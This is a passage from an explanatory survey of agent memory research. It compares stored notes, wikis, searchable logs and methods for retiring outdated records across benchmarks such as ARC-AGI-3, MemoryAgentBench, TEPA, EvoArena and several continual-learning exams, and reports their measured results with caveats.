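This is a good illustration of what to store, but weak evidence that shorter notes caused the better result, because Fable is a much newer model and would probably have played better with any memory. Running both models with no notes, or giving each the other's notes, would help separate the effect of the notes from that of the model.

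The experiments on instructions are more informative because they change one thing at a time. Anthropic told models working on the database stream of *Continual Learning Bench* to record only their failures. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 then lost most of the benefit of memory, although both had done well when told only that a memory folder existed. Sonnet 4.6 needed more guidance, and telling it to read its files first and test its explanations of wrong answers nearly doubled its score.

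Better notes did not always lead to a larger gain from memory, either. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both stored verified rules and scored about as high as Opus 5 when they had memory. But they scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without it, so they seem to have gained slightly less.

### Searching documents with and without a wiki

Anthropic also compared a wiki written by agents with direct search of the original files. It used about 350,000 internal files (420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 built the wiki by exploring the files, writing linked pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and measured how many of the grading criteria the answers met.

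| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions of dreaming | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did five points worse than search alone, though with only 25 questions that gap could easily be chance. The wiki was most useful as a guide to the originals, and combining it with search also saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

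On 24 questions about company mergers, agents that used a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents that only searched. More than half of these questions required information from several files, and many also involved judgement or arithmetic. In another legal task, where agents could usually find the relevant facts by searching single files, the wiki brought no clear benefit. In a third task, the wiki the agents wrote was larger than the documents it was based on (203 KB compared with 115 KB).

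A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), notes that the experiments used different models, data and grading, so they can't be combined into an overall ranking of memory methods, and that writing and maintaining a wiki takes extra computation. Kumar found that dreaming added nothing to log search on strong models. The two results may be compatible, since a wiki helps little when the answer is in one place and a capable model can find it.

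### PRO-LONG and the searchable log

The strongest evidence for keeping the full history comes from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University paper. Its harness logs every observation, action and result without summarising them. The agent searches the log with text search or with short Python programs that it writes.

Fox and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Each game has six to ten levels and no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules by playing. If a typical human needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

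$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\;1.15\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores only 0.25. Later levels count more toward the overall score. The agent can search the log without using actions, so looking up an earlier experiment is better than repeating it.

With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Even without the log, the agent could write notes and programs in its workspace and had up to about 250,000 tokens of recent context. In another test, Fox and colleagues wiped the workspace before every call to the model, which lets readers compare the value of the log with that of the agent's own files.

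| | Own files wiped | Own files kept |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 19.9% | 24.0% |
| Complete log | 40.7% | 41.2% |

Keeping its own files raised the agent's score by about four points when it had no log, but made almost no difference when it had one. Having the log raised the score by 17 to 21 points.

The agent also needed good tools to use the log. When it could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent with no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. The agent can use Python to simulate a game and plan moves as well as to search. But the agent without the log had Python too, so Python alone does not explain the result.

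How much the log helped depended on the game. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well in games where the current board shows almost everything the player needs to know.

These tests measure memory within a single game, since the harness starts each game with an empty log. To test memory across games, Fox and colleagues had agents play the dungeon game NetHack five times in a row, keeping the log throughout. Each score estimates how likely a human who got that far would be to win. The best score of the five games averaged 24.5% for GPT-5.6 with the log and 13.5% without it, and 11.3% and 5.1% for Kimi K3. In the first game, the log gave only a modest advantage. However, all five games used the same random seed, so an agent may have benefited from remembering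 that particular dungeon as well as from learning to play better.

Specialised harnesses could still do slightly better. With GPT-5.5, one called WorldModeler scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-3, using 5.8 times as many tokens as PRO-LONG. WorldModeler instructs the agent to build and update a simulator of each game. The simulator is also a kind of distillation, but the agent can test it by running it.

### Notes at the wrong level of detail

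Some notes are too general to act on, like the broad advice about puzzles that GPT-6 Luna saved in the Hermes harness.

Anthropic encountered a related problem when it had agents write briefs about a simulated company acquisition. The details of each contract mattered, but several agents were summarising them in one shared table, where they overwrote each other's work and left terms out. The brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts it was graded on. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki, so that one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word instead of summarising them. Coverage rose.

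A stored skill can also be too specific. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) tracks the files that agents wrote in seven runs of the PRO-LONG loop, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 and a smaller Qwen model. The paper treats each level as a separate task because a new level has a different layout and sometimes different conditions for winning. Agents wrote 2,319 scripts before moving to a new level, and they neither reused nor rewrote 74% of them afterwards.

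The scripts often contained details specific to one level. In the game sp80, a script for level 5 fixed the board at 19 rows and 19 columns as soon as it loaded, so the agent could not use it on level 6, which had a different board. When agents rewrote a script, they tended to keep the general rules and replace the details. In another game, the agent kept five functions describing how the game worked and replaced four that depended on the layout.

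Voyager keeps a growing library of programs. By contrast, an agent running Opus 5 stopped using most of its old scripts and still cleared all 183 levels. It could do this because the log still contained everything it needed to write new ones. Old scripts did the most damage when they carried a number that was right for one level into the next, where it was wrong. Replacing the fixed number with an input that the agent had to supply each time solved this problem.

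### The right note, unread

In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) says one of the main practical lessons of Continual-ARC is that a good note is useless if the agent doesn't see it. The harness usually failed to show the agent the right note even though the agent had written one.

Agents sometimes don't check their memory. On the database stream, Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering in less than half of cases, while the newer Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten. This helps explain why an instruction to read the files made such a difference to Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o's large, rarely used skill library may be another example of an agent not consulting what it has stored.

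The harness can avoid the problem by loading important notes automatically, but room for them is limited. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the other memory files. Its documentation warns that models follow long instruction files less reliably. An error in the loaded part reaches every session, so the notes in it most need checking.

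Keeping the raw record doesn't remove this difficulty. In PRO-LONG's tool experiment, the log was complete in every version, but the score ranged from 23.1% to 41.2% depending on which tools the agent had to search and analyse it.

### A guess filed as a fact

An agent can also find and follow a note that was only a guess. Before the seven runs they analysed, Wu and colleagues built an ARC-AGI-3 agent that kept its memory as prose and, over time, compressed 2,416 entries into 106. The agent saw a bar on the screen and inferred that the game limited its movement. It recorded this limit under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as true from then on.

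The note did not show that the guess was untested. Summarising made this worse because it kept the rule but dropped the observations behind it. If the agent had written the rule as a program, it could have run its recorded moves through the program and checked whether the predictions matched what happened. Agents using PRO-LONG sometimes do this.

Even Fable's tidy Pokémon notes contain a doubtful rule. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, the agent changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next try. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. But the success could have been luck, since catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance.

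An agent can correct a false note only if it has something to compare it with. In another Pokémon run, Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of Mt. Moon, a cave system it needed to cross. It used the building as a landmark, so it kept walking the wrong way and falling down a one-way ledge. After the third fall it gave up on the route, and it never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes. Claude compared them with the session log, found the error and rewrote the note. It crossed the mountain using the corrected version.

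Dreaming fixed the note, but only because the log was still there, so this result supports both memory systems and keeping the full history. It is a single case and doesn't show how often such corrections succeed. The agents in Wu and colleagues' seven runs also relied on the log. They added to their notes without removing old claims, and settled contradictions by checking the log.

### Which approach suits which work

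Keeping the full history is a sensible first choice when the tasks are related and the history fits in the context window. The agent doesn't have to predict what will matter, and Guan and colleagues found no average benefit from adding skills. Full history works less well for a mix of unrelated tasks, as Philip and colleagues found with a shared history, or when the record is too long.

For longer tasks, a complete log is safer if the agent is good at writing code and small details may become important later. ARC-AGI-3 suits this approach especially well because its observations are exact grids that a program can compare. A log of loosely worded conversations would be harder to search with code.

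Skills make the most sense for recurring procedures with strict requirements, such as filling in a report in a fixed format. An agent can also test a skill written as a program before saving it, which is rarely possible with written advice. Lorica recommends storing verified fixes and lessons that would be hard to rediscover, rather than whole conversations.

A wiki is worth building when people will ask many questions that draw on several documents in the same collection. Saving tokens may not be enough to justify it. If building one meant reading all 420 million tokens of the Stainless files once, and it then saved 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 21,000 questions to offset the reading. Anthropic's agents may have read much less than that, or read some files several times, but a company with only a few questions would need to value the more complete answers enough to justify building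 a wiki.

None of these choices requires deleting the original record. The largest log in Wu and colleagues' runs was 24.9 MB, which costs almost nothing to store. Goyal and Ray found that notes that had lost information were much harder to repair without the original history.

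## What happens when facts or tools change after the agent has learned them?

Keeping the original record makes a bad note easier to repair, but it also preserves notes that were correct when the agent wrote them but are now wrong. Suppose the owners of the product-review database convert electronics prices from cents to dollars. An agent that learned to divide those prices by a hundred now misreads all of them, and better retention makes the mistake last longer.

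Changes in facts or tools complicate testing. If a price changes and researchers retest an agent against the old answer, an agent that has learned the new price looks as if it has forgotten. Researchers need to update the answers. They also need to leave some facts unchanged, because otherwise an agent could pass by wiping its memory.

The price conversion is a changed fact. The old query still runs and returns a plausible number, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. A changed tool is easier to notice. If an update makes the query tool reject a command it used to accept, the agent gets an error, although the error may not indicate what to do instead. The migration in Asawa and colleagues' database stream included both kinds of change. A growing set of tools poses a different problem. If the company adds forty tools and leaves the old ones alone, everything the agent knows is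 still true, but it has more options and may choose badly.

### Selective forgetting in MemoryAgentBench

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench (unrelated to AgentMemoryBench) in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. The agent receives a long text in pieces, with instructions to memorise it, and then answers questions. The benchmark covers four abilities: accurate retrieval (finding the right passage), test-time learning (picking up a task from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories), long-range understanding (including summarising a whole novel), and selective forgetting (revising or dropping information that later information contradicts).

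The test of selective forgetting uses pairs of statements, one true and one altered to contradict it, with the altered one placed later in the text. Every statement has a serial number. The agent reads in the prompt that larger numbers are newer and that it should use the newest statement, so it doesn't have to detect a change or decide which source to trust. Some questions need one fact, such as the country where a tool was created, while others need several, such as the place where someone's spouse died.

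The table shows accuracy in per cent on texts of about 262,000 tokens, with models from 2024 and 2025. The last seven systems all used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | One fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, text in context | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, text in context | 60 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, text in context | 45 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, text in context | 36 | 5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 54 | 5 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 48 | 3 |
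| MemGPT | 28 | 3 |
| Cognee | 28 | 3 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 2 |
| MIRIX | 14 | 2 |
| Zep | 7 | 3 |

The memory systems are best compared with GPT-4o-mini on its own, which scored 45% on single facts. HippoRAG-v2 and plain keyword search did slightly better, and the other five did much worse. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because Hu and colleagues split the text into 4,096-token pieces for Mem0, Cognee, Zep and MIRIX to save money, and into 512-token pieces for the rest. GPT-4o-mini may also have benefited by accident. Its context window holds only 128,000 tokens, so the harness discarded the older half of the text, perhaps including some outdated facts. GPT-4.1-mini, which could hold the whole text, scored lower.

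Every system did poorly on questions that needed several facts. GPT-5-mini answered 78% of single-fact questions correctly. If it had found each fact as reliably in the multi-fact questions, it would have answered 61% of two-fact questions (0.78 × 0.78) and 37% of four-fact questions correctly. Its actual score was 28%, so linking the facts seems to have caused additional errors. The questions are answerable, since OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, got 80% right when the text was 6,000 tokens long, although it got only 14% right at 32,000.

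One objection is that the altered statements are false in the real world. A model that already knows where the tool was created may give the true answer, which the benchmark marks as a failure to forget. *CMI-Mem* (2026), which uses the benchmark to compare memory systems, warns that the answering model may rely on its own knowledge instead of what a system retrieves, so scores don't measure the memory system alone. Deployed agents face a similar conflict, though, because a model's weights also favour the old version of any fact that changed after its training.

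### When memory is worse than no memory

In ordinary work, agents rarely get serial numbers showing which facts are newer. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that the agent can discover only by failing. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and the agent learns which tool works for each kind of task. The first phase is stable, and the second brings light changes. The third is a full reversal, in which the tools that used to work stop working. In the fourth, the old conditions return.

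During the reversal, a system that only ever added to its memory succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, while a system with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. Zhou and colleagues call this memory pollution and measure it as the share of success that memory destroys:

$$\frac{S_{\text{no memory}} - S_{\text{memory}}}{S_{\text{no memory}}} = \frac{0.309 - 0.210}{0.309} \approx 0.32$$

The system succeeded about a third less often with memory than without it. The result was almost the same (20.3% with memory, 29.8% without) in a version with real data files, where the right tool changed for one file format but not for another.

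The remedy they propose, TEPA, retires records that new evidence contradicts. Each record has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is what it claims. The system counts how often later results support the record ($s$) and contradict it ($f$), and estimates how likely it is to be valid:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

It retires a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three results for the same key. The second condition matters most for well-established records, because a record with eight successes would need 21 contradictions before $q$ fell below 0.3. Retired records go to an archive, where ordinary searches don't find them, and new evidence can bring them back.

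TEPA succeeded on 95% of tasks during the reversal. Its failures came mostly in the first few tasks for each key, before enough contradictions had built up. Without the step that retires records that have become wrong, its success rate dropped to 21.1%. Clearing memory after failures gave 79.6%, so retiring only the wrong records worked better.

A deterministic program made the decisions in these experiments, not a language model. The scores show what happens to a system that follows its memory mechanically, and a language model might abandon a failing tool sooner. Zhou and colleagues' own analysis makes the role of this behaviour clear. If $\xi$ is the chance that the system retrieves an outdated record, $\eta$ the chance that it then follows the record, and $b$ the benefit from records that are still correct, memory does net harm when

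$$\xi\eta > b$$

For example, with $\xi = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.5$, memory raises the error rate unless its correct records improve the success rate by at least 40 percentage points. A more sceptical agent has a lower $\eta$. Asawa and colleagues observed that models kept using patterns after feedback had contradicted them, which suggests that $\eta$ is not always low.

Overwriting old values with new ones did no better than adding to memory, at 21.0%. This was largely due to the experiment's design, in which the overwriting system saved a tool only when it worked. After the reversal, the system kept retrieving the old tool, failing, and saving nothing to replace it. An overwriting system that also recorded failures might have recovered.

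Overwriting works well when the new value is stated outright. On MemoryAgentBench's single-fact questions with 6,000 tokens of text, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the answering model, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while a memory that kept everything scored 58.3%. TEPA did badly on the harder versions. It scored 4% on questions needing several facts, where keeping everything scored 8%, and 0% on single-fact questions with 262,000 tokens of text, where keeping everything scored 35%. Those tests used at most 100 questions each, but they suggest that retiring outdated facts doesn't help if the system can't find the current ones.

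In another test, with changing user preferences, TEPA with an extra checking step scored 91.0% overall, compared with 68.6% for plain overwriting, but a system without memory scored within 0.2 points of TEPA. TEPA kept memory from lowering scores in this test but did not make it useful, probably because the current session already contained the feedback needed for most answers.

### Losing solved tasks as the harness grows

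*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose harness keeps gaining tools, skills or helper agents. The benchmark has 17 streams and 802 tasks, drawn from two existing sets. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers office systems such as customer service and email, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of work with specialised software. Each stream has three to six stages. Items are added in order of how commonly they are needed, starting with the most common, and each task enters at the earliest stage where everything it needs is available. The researchers retest the agent on earlier tasks at every later stage.

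In deployment mode, the agent starts each stage with no experience from earlier ones, so any change in its score on old tasks comes from the harness or from chance. This mode tests whether a larger harness makes the agent worse at those tasks. In self-evolving mode, the agent practises on a separate set of tasks at each stage and carries forward what it learns, such as memories or revised instructions. This mode also tests whether experience with a smaller harness is still useful in a larger one.

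In deployment mode, an agent can fail a task it previously solved even though neither its weights nor its memory has changed. The harness describes the available options to the model, so adding options changes the model's input and can change its choices. In the Agents' Last Exam stream for helper agents, the lead agent has no tools of its own and must delegate all the work. It has two helpers to choose from at first and 24 by the last stage, although the average task needs only about two.

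The table compares runs where the agent had only the items each task needed with runs where it had everything released so far. All the agents used GPT-5 (2025). The first two score columns show pass rates in per cent, and the last shows the worst average backward transfer in deployment mode.

| What grew | EnterpriseOps-Gym | Agents' Last Exam | Worst backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0 → 30.2 | 11.6 → 12.2 | −5.3% |
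| Skills | 18.9 → 18.9 | 7.4 → 8.3 | −4.0% |
| Helper agents | 6.5 → 8.8 | 5.3 → 4.2 | −34.7% |

A larger set of tools raised pass rates, apparently because the agent found uses for tools the task didn't strictly need. The larger set also raised token use on EnterpriseOps-Gym from 27 million to 76 million. Skills made little difference, probably because GPT-5 rarely opened them.

The −34.7% is a relative change that amounts to losing only about one solved task. It comes from the Agents' Last Exam tasks with helper agents, where the pass rate was only about 4% to 5%, or about three of the 63 tasks that the results table covers. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which Ke and colleagues ran separately, solved more of these tasks. Its pass rate was 16.9% with only the necessary helpers and 15.3% with the full pool, a difference within the margin of error. The paper's opening figure shows larger drops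 of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents, presumably for selected streams.

The evidence about how such losses happen is better. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the agent more often stopped calling helpers that had been part of its earlier success than delegated work to the wrong new ones. Its choice of helpers changed by 25% on tasks it had lost, compared with 13% on tasks it still solved. Some of the lost tasks would probably also have failed on a second try with the original pool, so not all of this change is due to the pool's growth.

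Self-evolving mode produced some large gains. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, when the set of tools grew, a method that stores reflections on past attempts raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. When the set of helper agents grew, Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness's code, raised the pass rate from 8.8% to 18.5%. On Agents' Last Exam, most methods scored close to or below the result without adaptation.

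Better retention sometimes came with worse learning. GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after feedback, had positive backward transfer as tools were added, but its forward transfer on Agents' Last Exam was −28.5%. Forward transfer in this benchmark compares scores on a stage's new tasks before and after the agent practises at that stage. Practice therefore made the agent worse at the kind of work it had practised. Pass rates are low here too, and the result may again depend on a few tasks.

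The benchmark never changes or removes a tool, so it measures the effect of adding tools but not the effect of outdated knowledge. Real harnesses add, change and remove tools. Ke and colleagues note that OpenAI's public collection of skills has had updates and removals as well as additions.

### Old rules that still apply in EvoArena

Sometimes an old rule is out of date in one place and still correct in another. For example, a company may change its permission rules in a new software release while some customers stay on the old release. An agent that replaces the old rule with the new one will make mistakes for those customers, and will be unprepared if the company reverses the update. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this state collapse.

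The benchmark has three parts, each made of chains of related tasks. The terminal part starts with 89 command-line tasks and changes the conditions up to four times. In one chain, the agent must always publish a web page on port 8080, but the deployment method, file path, permissions and branch rules change. The software part follows the development of 12 code projects through 50 chains. In the preference part, the agent answers multiple-choice questions about users whose tastes shift over long conversations. One user likes intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and later prefers gentle walks.

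Xu and colleagues also propose EvoMem, which adds a dated history of changes to an agent's memory. Whenever the agent revises a memory, EvoMem saves the old version, the new version, the reason for the change and the evidence behind it. The agent still searches its latest memory, but it also retrieves past changes that seem relevant to the task.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent for eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For terminal tasks and preferences, a chain counts only if the agent gets every step right. For software, the chain score is the share of steps the agent completes before its first failure.

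| Part | Steps, without → with EvoMem | Chains, without → with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 43.6 → 46.0 | 21.5 → 27.6 |
| Software | 27.9 → 28.3 | 10.0 → 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 → 49.0 | 40.0 → 43.2 |

Without EvoMem, the agents averaged 39.6% on individual steps. The terminal scores are weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that agents struggle with changing environments. The terminal agent has no lasting memory unless the researchers add one, and it gets complete instructions for each version, so the previous version can't mislead it. The low scores may just mean that the tasks are hard. Chain scores would also be lower than step scores without any confusion about versions, because completing a chain requires solving every step. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of terminal steps, so it would complete only about 10% of five-step chains if its results were independent, but it completed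 31.8%.

The terminal gains combine the benefit of having any memory with the benefit of keeping a history of changes. The preference part isolates the benefit of the history better, because those agents already had a memory system. EvoMem raised their accuracy by 1.7 points on average, though one of the eight models got worse. In a breakdown by question type, accuracy rose 5.2 points both on questions about how a preference had developed and on questions that combined several preferences. On questions where two preferences competed, it fell from 29.5% to 28.6%, a difference of about one question. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

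On software tasks, the history seems to have helped agents avoid breaking existing code. In tests with three models, the share of tasks in which the agent broke something that previously worked fell from 9.1% to 6.3%.

### Choosing a remedy

The four main remedies differ in what they do with the old record and in how much evidence supports them.

| Remedy | Treatment of the old record | Main evidence | Main weakness |
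|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The new value replaces it | 89.0% on stated facts, against 58.3% for keeping everything (Zhou and colleagues) | Loses rules that still apply elsewhere |
| Dating | It stays, with a date or a history of changes | 1.7 points higher on changing preferences (Xu and colleagues) | The agent may not use the dates correctly |
| Retiring | It moves to an archive | 95% after a hidden reversal, against 21% for keeping everything (Zhou and colleagues) | Requires matching old and new records |
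| Re-checking | A trial decides whether the agent uses it | Raised overwriting from 68.6% to 86.3% on preferences (Zhou and colleagues) | Requires a trial that the agent can run |

Dates alone don't seem to be enough to prevent outdated answers. The serial numbers in MemoryAgentBench show order as clearly as dates could, but most systems still gave outdated answers. In Zhou and colleagues' test on the 6,000-token text, a system that preferred recent memories scored 51.0%, lower than one that kept everything without preference. The newest records in a store may be unrelated to the question.

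Retiring avoids this by comparing only records with the same key, but the system has to assign the keys correctly. In their tests, Zhou and colleagues assigned keys using fixed rules, which suit tool settings and stated facts better than loosely worded notes. When they corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%, still far above the 21.5% achieved by keeping every record.

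Most of the evidence for re-checking concerns new records. In the preference test, the system ran up to three trials before using a record, including one to see whether the record did harm where it shouldn't apply. These trials could also keep some guesses from being stored as facts. There is less evidence for re-checking old records, although in one Pokémon run Claude corrected a misplaced landmark in its notes by comparing them with the log.

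These remedies don't directly address a growing set of tools, because adding tools doesn't make existing records out of date. Hiding the tools a task doesn't need isn't an obvious solution either, since GPT-5 solved fewer tasks when it had only the tools it needed.

TEPA and EvoMem both keep the old version, but TEPA excludes it from ordinary searches, while EvoMem can bring it back when it seems relevant. TEPA's approach is safer when only one value can be correct at a time. But for the company with customers on two software releases, TEPA could retire a rule that half of them still need. Including the release number in the key would let the agent keep both rules active, as long as it knows which release each customer uses.

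## How well do agents learn in work that resembles real jobs?

Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks that place agents in working conditions closer to those of real jobs. A programmer, for example, has to answer colleagues' messages, meet deadlines and work with code written months ago. If customers use two releases of a product, the programmer also has to remember which rule applies to which customer.

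### A simulated university term

*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced StuLife, an early benchmark designed as a student's term at university. Its 1,284 tasks include attending lessons in eight courses, choosing next term's courses, reserving library seats, joining clubs and sitting exams. The agent has to be in the right classroom at the right time, and exam questions draw on lessons from weeks earlier. DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the material, and the researchers inspected a sample by hand.

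The overall score gives up to 50 points for exams, 30 for attendance and 20 for daily life on campus. In August 2025, the best model, GPT-5, scored 17.9 out of 100, while humans scored 85.2. GPT-5 succeeded on 6.5% of the tasks that required older knowledge and 4.7% of the tasks it had to start by itself, such as going to a weekly class without a reminder.

Forgetting and lack of initiative are hard to separate because midterm exams take place in the classroom, so an agent that doesn't turn up fails them whatever it remembers. The benchmark also barely distinguished between models, since Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 13.3. Cai and colleagues found that better prompts and added memory could improve the results, but agents still often forgot what they had learned and failed to act on their own.

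### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark of 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. The tasks cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and the agent must pass each level to unlock the next.

In one ladder, the agent joins a team whose chips use an outdated version of an open processor design. It first works out which of the newer bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes fault notices for customers. The agent uses simulated applications such as email and Slack, whose records persist from one level to the next. It also keeps its memory across all 120 tasks.

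An evaluation agent compares each submission with a checklist that the professionals wrote, and the submission fails if it misses any item. In the first trial, the agent being tested gets one submission per level. In the second, if its submission fails, it is told the general category of the problem and can revise its work once. The table shows results for six of the 17 systems, in per cent.

| System | Levels passed, trial 1 | Levels passed, trial 2 | All five levels passed, trial 2 |
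|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Hermes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Across the 17 systems in the second trial, the median pass rate fell from 62.5% at level 1 to 8.3% at level 5. This drop doesn't show that agents fail to learn, because the average checklist grows from 19 items to 37 and levels the agent never reaches count as failures. An agent with a constant 97.5% chance of satisfying each item, independently of the others, would pass the first level 62% of the time but all five levels only about 3% of the time.

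Agents that had passed more levels of a ladder were more likely to pass the next one. They passed level 2 on a median of 55% of the tasks where they had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of the tasks where they had passed level 4. Experience from the earlier levels may have helped, but the tasks where agents get as far as level 4 are also the ones that suit them best. The researchers caution that the rates reflect both effects.

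Separating them requires a stateless run, which the researchers did not carry out. They describe a possible version that would reset the agent's memory before each task, which would measure learning from one ladder to another but not within a ladder. Measuring learning within a ladder would require starting an agent at, say, level 4 with the necessary files but no experience of levels 1 to 3. The benchmark allows this, but the published experiments use only complete ladders.

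The share of levels passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points in the second trial, which gave agents both feedback and another attempt. Much of this improvement may come from agents correcting the same piece of work rather than doing the next one better. Chance also affects the results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw passed fewer levels in the second trial, despite the extra attempts.

The harness made a larger difference. In the second trial, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes may help models reuse experience, or it may simply help them do the work. Here too, stateless runs would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

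All-or-nothing marking also magnifies the effect of small grading errors. The evaluation agent agreed with human graders on 96.9% of 732 checklist items. If it wrongly rejected 3.1% of satisfied items at random, it would fail a perfect submission with 27 items more than half the time. Errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous cases, which would make such failures less common. Agreement on whole submissions would be a better measure of how reliable the pass rates are.

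### Machine-learning research with and without memory

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared stateful and stateless runs. Their agents do machine-learning research, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind a set of measurements. An agent has 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments and submit as many solutions as it likes. It then chooses one as final. A hidden test then scores all the submitted solutions.

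The tasks come in nine streams of three to five related problems. In one stream, the agent forecasts traffic on four road networks. The stateful agent keeps its conversation and files throughout a stream. Datasets have neutral names so that agents can't recognise them and recall a known solution.

Besides the quality of the first and final solutions, the researchers measured how quickly each agent found good ones. If $B$ is the time allowed and $r(t)$ the best hidden score among the solutions submitted by time $t$, the search score is

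$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r(t)\,dt$$

Before the first valid submission, $r(t)$ is zero. Suppose that in a 30-minute run, an agent submits a solution worth 0.6 after 10 minutes and one worth 0.8 after 20. Its search score is $(0 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 10)/30 = 0.47$. If the first solution had come after 5 minutes, the search score would be 0.57, even though the final solution would be the same.

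The table shows the gains from carried-over state, in points out of 100. The gains exclude the first task in each stream, because the agent has no experience yet.

| Agent | Minutes to first solution, stateless → stateful | Gain, first solution | Gain, search score | Gain, final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 → 9.5 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 → 7.7 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
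| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 → 7.7 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 → 6.1 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 → 8.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions on average. The stateful agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the deadline. When Qin and colleagues measured time from each agent's first valid solution, the search gain almost disappeared for every agent except Sonnet.

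Even Sonnet's final gain came mostly from two of the nine streams, where it improved by 41.2 and 18.5 points. Its average gain on the other seven was about 1.2 points. The smaller search gains are also uncertain. The researchers repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the 6.1-point gain in the table. The other agents had only one pair of runs each.

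Four of the five agents also submitted fewer solutions per task when they kept their state. Experience can narrow an agent's search. In one stream, for example, Opus 5 missed the deadline on the first task, then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. On a later task it followed the rule, trained on only part of the data and submitted two solutions. It scored 0.978, while the stateless agent submitted eight solutions and scored 0.998. The computer was also overloaded during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

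In a separate test with energy data, agents started each task in a new session and could carry over only written cards about earlier experiments. Some received cards from the same stream, and others received cards from unrelated streams. Compared with having no cards, Sonnet's final solutions improved by 14.7 points with cards from the same stream and 14.9 with unrelated ones. GPT-5.4's improved by 5.0 and 4.8. Some of the unrelated cards also described forecasting work, so agents may have benefited from general forecasting advice rather than from knowledge of the data. The test covered only four tasks per agent.

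### Ordinary tasks without a reset

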